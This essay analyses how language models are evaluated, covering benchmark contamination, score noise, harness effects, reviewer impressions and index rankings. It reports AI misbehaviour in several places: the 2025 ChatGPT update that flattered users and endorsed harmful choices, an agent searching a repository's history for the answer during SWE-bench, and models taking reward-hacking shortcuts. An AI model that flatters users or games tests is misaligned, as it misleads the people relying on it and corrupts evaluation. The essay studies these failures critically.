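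The wider claim about semantic duplicates needs more caution. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one, but the paper's example is a function that flattens a nested list, which a coding model ought to have seen. Spiesberger and colleagues also estimate that duplicates at a realistic rate raise scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark by 10 to 11 percentage points. That estimate comes from artificial duplicates of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and they found no natural MuSR duplicates in the data they searched. The experiment shows that rare duplicates can raise scores, but not how much any published score is inflated.

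Agents can also find answers during the test, which cleaning the training data can't prevent. Lambert cites an open model run on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. In 24% of its attempts, the model searched the project's history for the later change that contained the fix.

### Run-to-run noise

Reasoning models usually perform best when their output is sampled with some randomness, so the same model's score varies from run to run. While developing Olmo 3, Lambert's team tested 14 models three times each and measured how much the scores varied. The first column of figures below gives the standard deviations from the lecture. The second multiplies each one by about 2.77. Two equally good models with independent noise should score within that distance of each other about 95% of the time.

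| Benchmark | Standard deviation, in points | Gap that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2024 (maths contest, mean of 32 runs) | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding, mean of 10 runs) | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |
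| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |

As a rule, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two press releases as noise. That threshold is too low for GPQA, where chance alone often produces a gap of two points. On MMLU, a one-point gap can reflect a real difference if both models were tested under identical conditions, but models from different companies rarely are.

Averaging helps because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. The standard deviation of a mean of k independent runs is the single-run standard deviation divided by √k. LiveCodeBench's 0.29 after ten runs thus implies about 0.92 for one, which would put it among the noisy tests. This fits Lambert's statement in his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that ten runs moved the test from the high-variance group to a stable setting. The test has few questions, so repeating it took little compute. A tester would need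 about 17 runs of each model to bring the threshold for GPQA down to one point. Repetition doesn't correct for leaked questions or a badly chosen prompt, since those push every run in the same direction.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. For agents, it also includes the tools and prompts around the model. Small choices in the harness can affect scores more than any of the noise above. Lambert reports that on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long raised its score by 6 to 15 points. His most extreme example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In one of its environments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one.

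That harness was built for a single environment, but general settings also have large effects. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the session. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it used one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

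Lambert had conceded OpenAI's side of this argument in 2024, when he wrote that open models usually lose points because testers use setups that don't match the models' training. A fixed setup can understate a model's performance. For example, if customers will use a model with its reasoning kept between steps, a test that discards the reasoning doesn't measure how the model performs under those conditions. But a developer that designs its own setup can keep adjusting it until the score looks good.

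ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of setup. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, says the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's system, at a cost of $19,000. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with the special setup, and puts its score with the standard one about 30 points lower.

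That difference is much larger than the gap between the leading models. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Readers can't learn much from a gap that small unless they know which setup each model used.

### A common standard, and the tools people built

In the October 2024 essay, Lambert proposed that makers of open models agree on a default set of tests for pretrained models and another for finished assistants. Each developer would also publish the settings that suit its model, in a form others could run with the same software. He wanted every substantial open release to include its decontamination procedure. He also asked the leaders of open-model companies to support the "boring work" of standardising evaluation, even if it slowed training.

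When Nous Research released Hermes 3, an open model, Lambert criticised its evaluation but overlooked a statement that the company had used the default settings of EleutherAI's harness. He corrected the post but still wasn't convinced by the scores. The defaults included a multiple-choice version of BigBench Hard, a reasoning test, which he thought made little sense for a model trained to write out its reasoning. Anyone could reproduce the result, but it was a poor measure of how good the model was. This is why he wanted model-specific settings as well as shared defaults, much as ARC Prize now reports two scores.

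He expected a standard to emerge eventually, built on the harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Two years later, in his 2026 lecture, Lambert lists that harness with 13,500 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, has 2,500, and Ai2's OLMES has 390. Stars favour older projects and don't measure use, but they suggest that EleutherAI's tool remains a common reference point.

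It hasn't become the standard he forecast, partly because of its design. Biderman and colleagues write that it supplies careful defaults for running each test but deliberately doesn't specify which tests matter. Experienced users can also change any setting, so two teams can both use it and report scores that aren't comparable. *OLMES* (2024) goes further by prescribing details such as the question format and the solved examples in the prompt, but it began with multiple-choice questions and left for later the tests of written answers that post-training teams like Lambert's need most.

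Lambert also explained in 2024 that new teams build their own tools because they need complete control to understand their results, and each new tool makes agreement harder. Ai2, for example, now has olmo-eval in addition to OLMES. It is a 2026 tool for testing models still in development, and it had 64 stars when Lambert listed it. Even with one shared suite, readers would still have to interpret the results. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to people using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests, as a single measure of how far open models trail closed ones, because this hides what the models can do.

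Newer tools are moving towards letting a team write code once and use it both to train and to test a model. Lambert didn't forecast this, but he presents it as where the tools are heading. Prime Intellect's verifiers library, with 4,400 stars, comes with a public hub of more than 2,500 environments, which are tasks with automatic checks that developers can use for both purposes. Sharing the code should remove many of the format mismatches that lower open models' scores. It also makes it easier to train on the test, so a score from one of these environments means little unless the developer discloses which tasks it held back from training.

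## Can a reviewer's judgement replace benchmark scores?

In 2024 Lambert's gold standard for comparing models was a company's private A/B test on its real users. In April 2025 OpenAI ran one on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and got a misleading result. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, but had to withdraw it within days. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that something was wrong.

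### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT became markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an interview for ChinaTalk, *The AI Attention War*, Lambert recalled that it had cheered on a user who claimed to have realised that bulimia was right for them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

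OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Results on the fixed tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Experienced staff also try each model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a post of the same name, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the vibe checks.

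The trouble began in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas a standard reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared.

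An extra signal can outweigh the main signal's penalty for flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. If the thumbs signal has weight w relative to the main one, flattery changes the total reward by 2w − 1, so it raises the reward when w exceeds one half. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a model trained on several rewards will optimize the simplest one, and pleasing people is simple.

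The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, among other things. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Chatbot Arena users do both. If Schulman is right, collecting more votes won't remove the problem.

Lambert attributed ChatGPT's flattery to a simple error in training and evaluation, though many respected people in his circles thought OpenAI had done it on purpose to keep users coming back. Sycophancy was already prohibited in OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and people who train model behaviour at several labs had told him they weren't thinking about user retention. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for ChinaTalk, replied that OpenAI had just hired an executive who had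 built Facebook's systems for holding users' attention, and that commercial pressure usually overrides engineers in the end. Lambert admitted that he didn't know who at OpenAI makes the final decisions.

Lambert's explanation fits the April events better, since a badly weighted reward is enough to cause them. Schneider's worry is mostly about what companies will do later, so an accident in 2025 can't confirm it or rule it out.

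Lambert took his lesson from Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." One episode is weak evidence that they usually are. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine. The testers also didn't identify the fault. They worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Their unease was a good reason to delay the release and investigate further. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch and to add tests for sycophancy, which might detect the problem next time.

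### The "post-benchmark era"

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both models for coding agents, which carry out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. Lambert reviewed them within a week in Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026). He had used both on his own work, including data analysis, code examples for his book and routine jobs in git, the tool programmers use to track changes.

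Earlier versions of Codex had regularly failed at basic git operations, and he found the new one far better. He also thought it was slightly better than Claude at finding bugs, though he based this largely on what other people had written and hadn't seen the benefit himself. Claude needed less supervision. When he asked for a routine task, such as tidying a set of changes and submitting them, Claude generally understood what he meant, while Codex might skip files or put things in odd places. He would recommend Claude to anyone with little software experience.

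Lambert "barely looked" at the benchmark scores. He noticed that Opus was a bit better at search and that Codex used far fewer tokens per answer, but neither difference convinced him that one was a much better model. From 2023 to 2025, he argues, labs were still adding basic abilities such as tool use and extended reasoning, so users could feel the difference when scores rose. By 2026 the leading models were too close for users to feel it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes the top models as converging and competition as moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness.

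The essay is less radical than its title suggests. Lambert claims that reactions to a release "barely matter" when they rest on benchmarks. He repeats this in his course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, where he also tells students that developers base every training decision on benchmark numbers, including which version of a model to ship.

He supports the claim with two opposite examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 with excellent scores, and Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, asked whether Google was retaking the lead. By February, Lambert wrote, Gemini had effectively no impact on coding agents. But he also describes Google's return to the lead as the "collective vibe" of the time, so if the scores were wrong, people's impressions were equally wrong. Gemini's low use may also reflect Google's coding products more than the model.

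Anthropic's Claude 4, released in May 2025, had modest benchmark scores but proved very useful for programming. Lambert's first impressions missed this too. In Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), he called the benchmarks "meh" and his own vibe tests "good, but not good enough to break my habits". He expected Anthropic's business to have a much lower ceiling than OpenAI's or Google's. He also said he wasn't the intended audience, because most of his code was one-off hacks. A month later he was changing his mind.

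The improvement had shown up on one benchmark, Anthropic's test of how often its models took shortcuts that satisfied a training signal without doing anything useful. Claude 4 did much better on it than its predecessor. Lambert wrote at the time that this test summed up much of the release. The result was in Anthropic's technical documentation, where few readers would have looked.

### One reviewer's tasks and habits

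Arena votes are also impressions. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison quotes, called them "vibemarking" and preferred them to benchmarks. Unlike a visitor casting a vote, Lambert uses the models for real work over a longer time and explains his verdict. The longer use is the less reliable difference. When he wrote the February essay, he had used the two models evenly for only a few days, after months of heavy use of Claude, so he may have been judging partly how well Codex suited habits he had learned elsewhere.

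His reasons make up for some of this. In his March 2026 Interconnects review, *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex*, he judges agents on correctness, ease of use, speed and cost. He puts OpenAI's model ahead on difficult coding, speed, usage limits and handling of long sessions, but admits that he picks between GPT and Claude "mostly based on my mood" and still opens Claude first in the morning, partly for its charm. Charm might sway an Arena voter just as much, but the vote wouldn't show it. A reader who doesn't care about charm could take Lambert's review as a reason to choose GPT-5.4.

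A small sample is enough to find large faults. If an agent fails at a routine operation half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of exposing it, which is why Lambert could trust his experience with git. Small differences are much harder to detect. If two agents are equally good and a reviewer compares them on 20 tasks, each has a 25% chance of winning at least 12. The reviewer would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent that is better on 60% of tasks. Lambert described the margins between Opus and Codex as small, so after a week of use he could say which one irritated him but could hardly judge which was better overall.

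Nobody can repeat his week of testing, either, because companies change the models they serve, sometimes by accident. In September 2025 Willison reported that Anthropic had admitted bugs had reduced the quality of some Claude answers for days at a time. Anyone reviewing Claude on those days might have blamed the model for a fault in the service.

Readers of the February essay raised some of these problems in their replies on Interconnects. One asked which tasks Lambert had used. Another, who works on about a million lines of code, reached the opposite verdict. He said that Codex followed instructions far better over long periods, while Claude did things nobody had asked for, and that he would never write the sort of short prompt Lambert had described. Zvi Mowshowitz largely agreed with Lambert in *Claude Opus 4.6*, preferring Opus for most work and treating Codex as a viable alternative for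 coding.

Each verdict on Codex may be right for the person who gave it. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of prompt matters. They rewrote basic Python exercises to suit four invented users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. An answer that solved the exercise beat one that didn't. Otherwise, the winner depended on the user's tastes. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model.

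| Invented user | Original prompt | Prompt rewritten for the user | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

Judges playing beginners preferred the smaller model because it explained things like a tutor, while GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions. The preference reversed when the prompts reflected the beginner's situation. Neutral rewording hardly changed anything, so the personal details probably mattered more than the rephrasing. The exact figures are less reliable, since a small check against human judges was inconclusive for the personalised prompts.

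Itzhak and colleagues also surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and 86% had at some point come across a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. This shows that the experience is common among such users, but not how often it happens or whether their impressions were accurate.

Readers could use a review like Lambert's with more confidence if he published the tasks, the prompts and the number of failures. Writing in *Interconnects* in October, Lambert (2026) made a similar demand of other evaluators, objecting that a private benchmark requires "complete trust" in its builder because outsiders can't find the mistakes. His readers have to trust him in much the same way. He also has a commercial interest, since *Interconnects* is sold to potential subscribers partly on the promise that he tries the expensive products so they need buy only the worthwhile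 ones.

Asking many people for their impressions isn't a safe alternative. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, Lambert asked for opinions online and got a mixed response, despite the model's superb scores. On his podcast, he and his co-host, Florian Brand, discussed an allegation that Moonshot had paid people to praise the model without disclosing the payment. The only evidence Lambert knew of was one person's screenshot, but he thought many companies did the same.

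Brand attributed the mixed response to the best-known index using fairly short tasks with clear goals. He contrasted it with ProgramBench, a longer test that requires a model to explore and on which Kimi seemed weaker. If he is right, people were noticing a weakness that a more suitable benchmark could measure.

### How far behind are open models?

In an April 2026 essay, Lambert argued against using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a single measure of the gap between open and closed models. He wrote that leading US labs pay huge sums for training environments, and that the labs following them, often Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. This lets their open models keep up on coding and anything else that resembles the index's tests. He expected these models to struggle more with specialised work in fields such as law and accounting, though he admitted that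 evidence in those fields was very limited. He also found open models less robust in long sessions.

Six months later, Artificial Analysis showed how much the choice of tests matters. On the old version of its index, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked about fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Version 5 appeared within days, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and eight closed models now beat Kimi, although the model hadn't changed. Lambert recalled that Kimi trailed Astra by 20 points on Terminal-Bench Science, which makes up 15% of the new index. If the index is a plain weighted average, that test alone lowers Kimi's score by 3 points relative to Astra's (0.15 × 20).

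Lambert thought the old index had overrated open models and the new ranking looked reasonable, but he feared that it might come to give too little weight to the routine work that open models do well. Artificial Analysis accepts that its index won't suit every use but maintains that no other metric is more useful for comparing models overall. Lambert has some sympathy for this position. He wrote that everyone who builds a benchmark needs one number that people can discuss, and that every way of combining scores has a drawback.

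Averaging benchmark scores may lose less information than Lambert's April essay suggests, because scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that a model's known scores help predict its missing ones. However, predicting one benchmark from others doesn't show that any of them predicts usefulness, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that developers rarely check benchmarks against results in actual use.

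*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) proposes a possible fix for benchmark scores, which is to change the weights within a benchmark until its ranking of models matches a given set of preferences. The new weights also ranked unseen models accurately, including much larger ones, so existing tests may contain more useful information than their usual averages show. However, the experiments used reward models, which only approximate what people want.

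Lambert still uses composite scores. On his podcast of 2 December 2026, he estimated that Amazon's new open model, Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models. He took its score of 38 on version 5 of the index, found the leading closed model it had most recently overtaken, and counted the time since that model's release. By the same method, earlier American open models were eight or nine months behind and Chinese ones four to six, "depending how you measure".

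This is a sensible use of an index, because no reviewer has tried all those models on the same tasks. The six-month figure still depends on Artificial Analysis's choice of tests and averages over abilities that a particular customer may not need. For a company deciding whether to adopt Ergo, the lecture's advice to run its own evaluations and control the whole setup is more useful.
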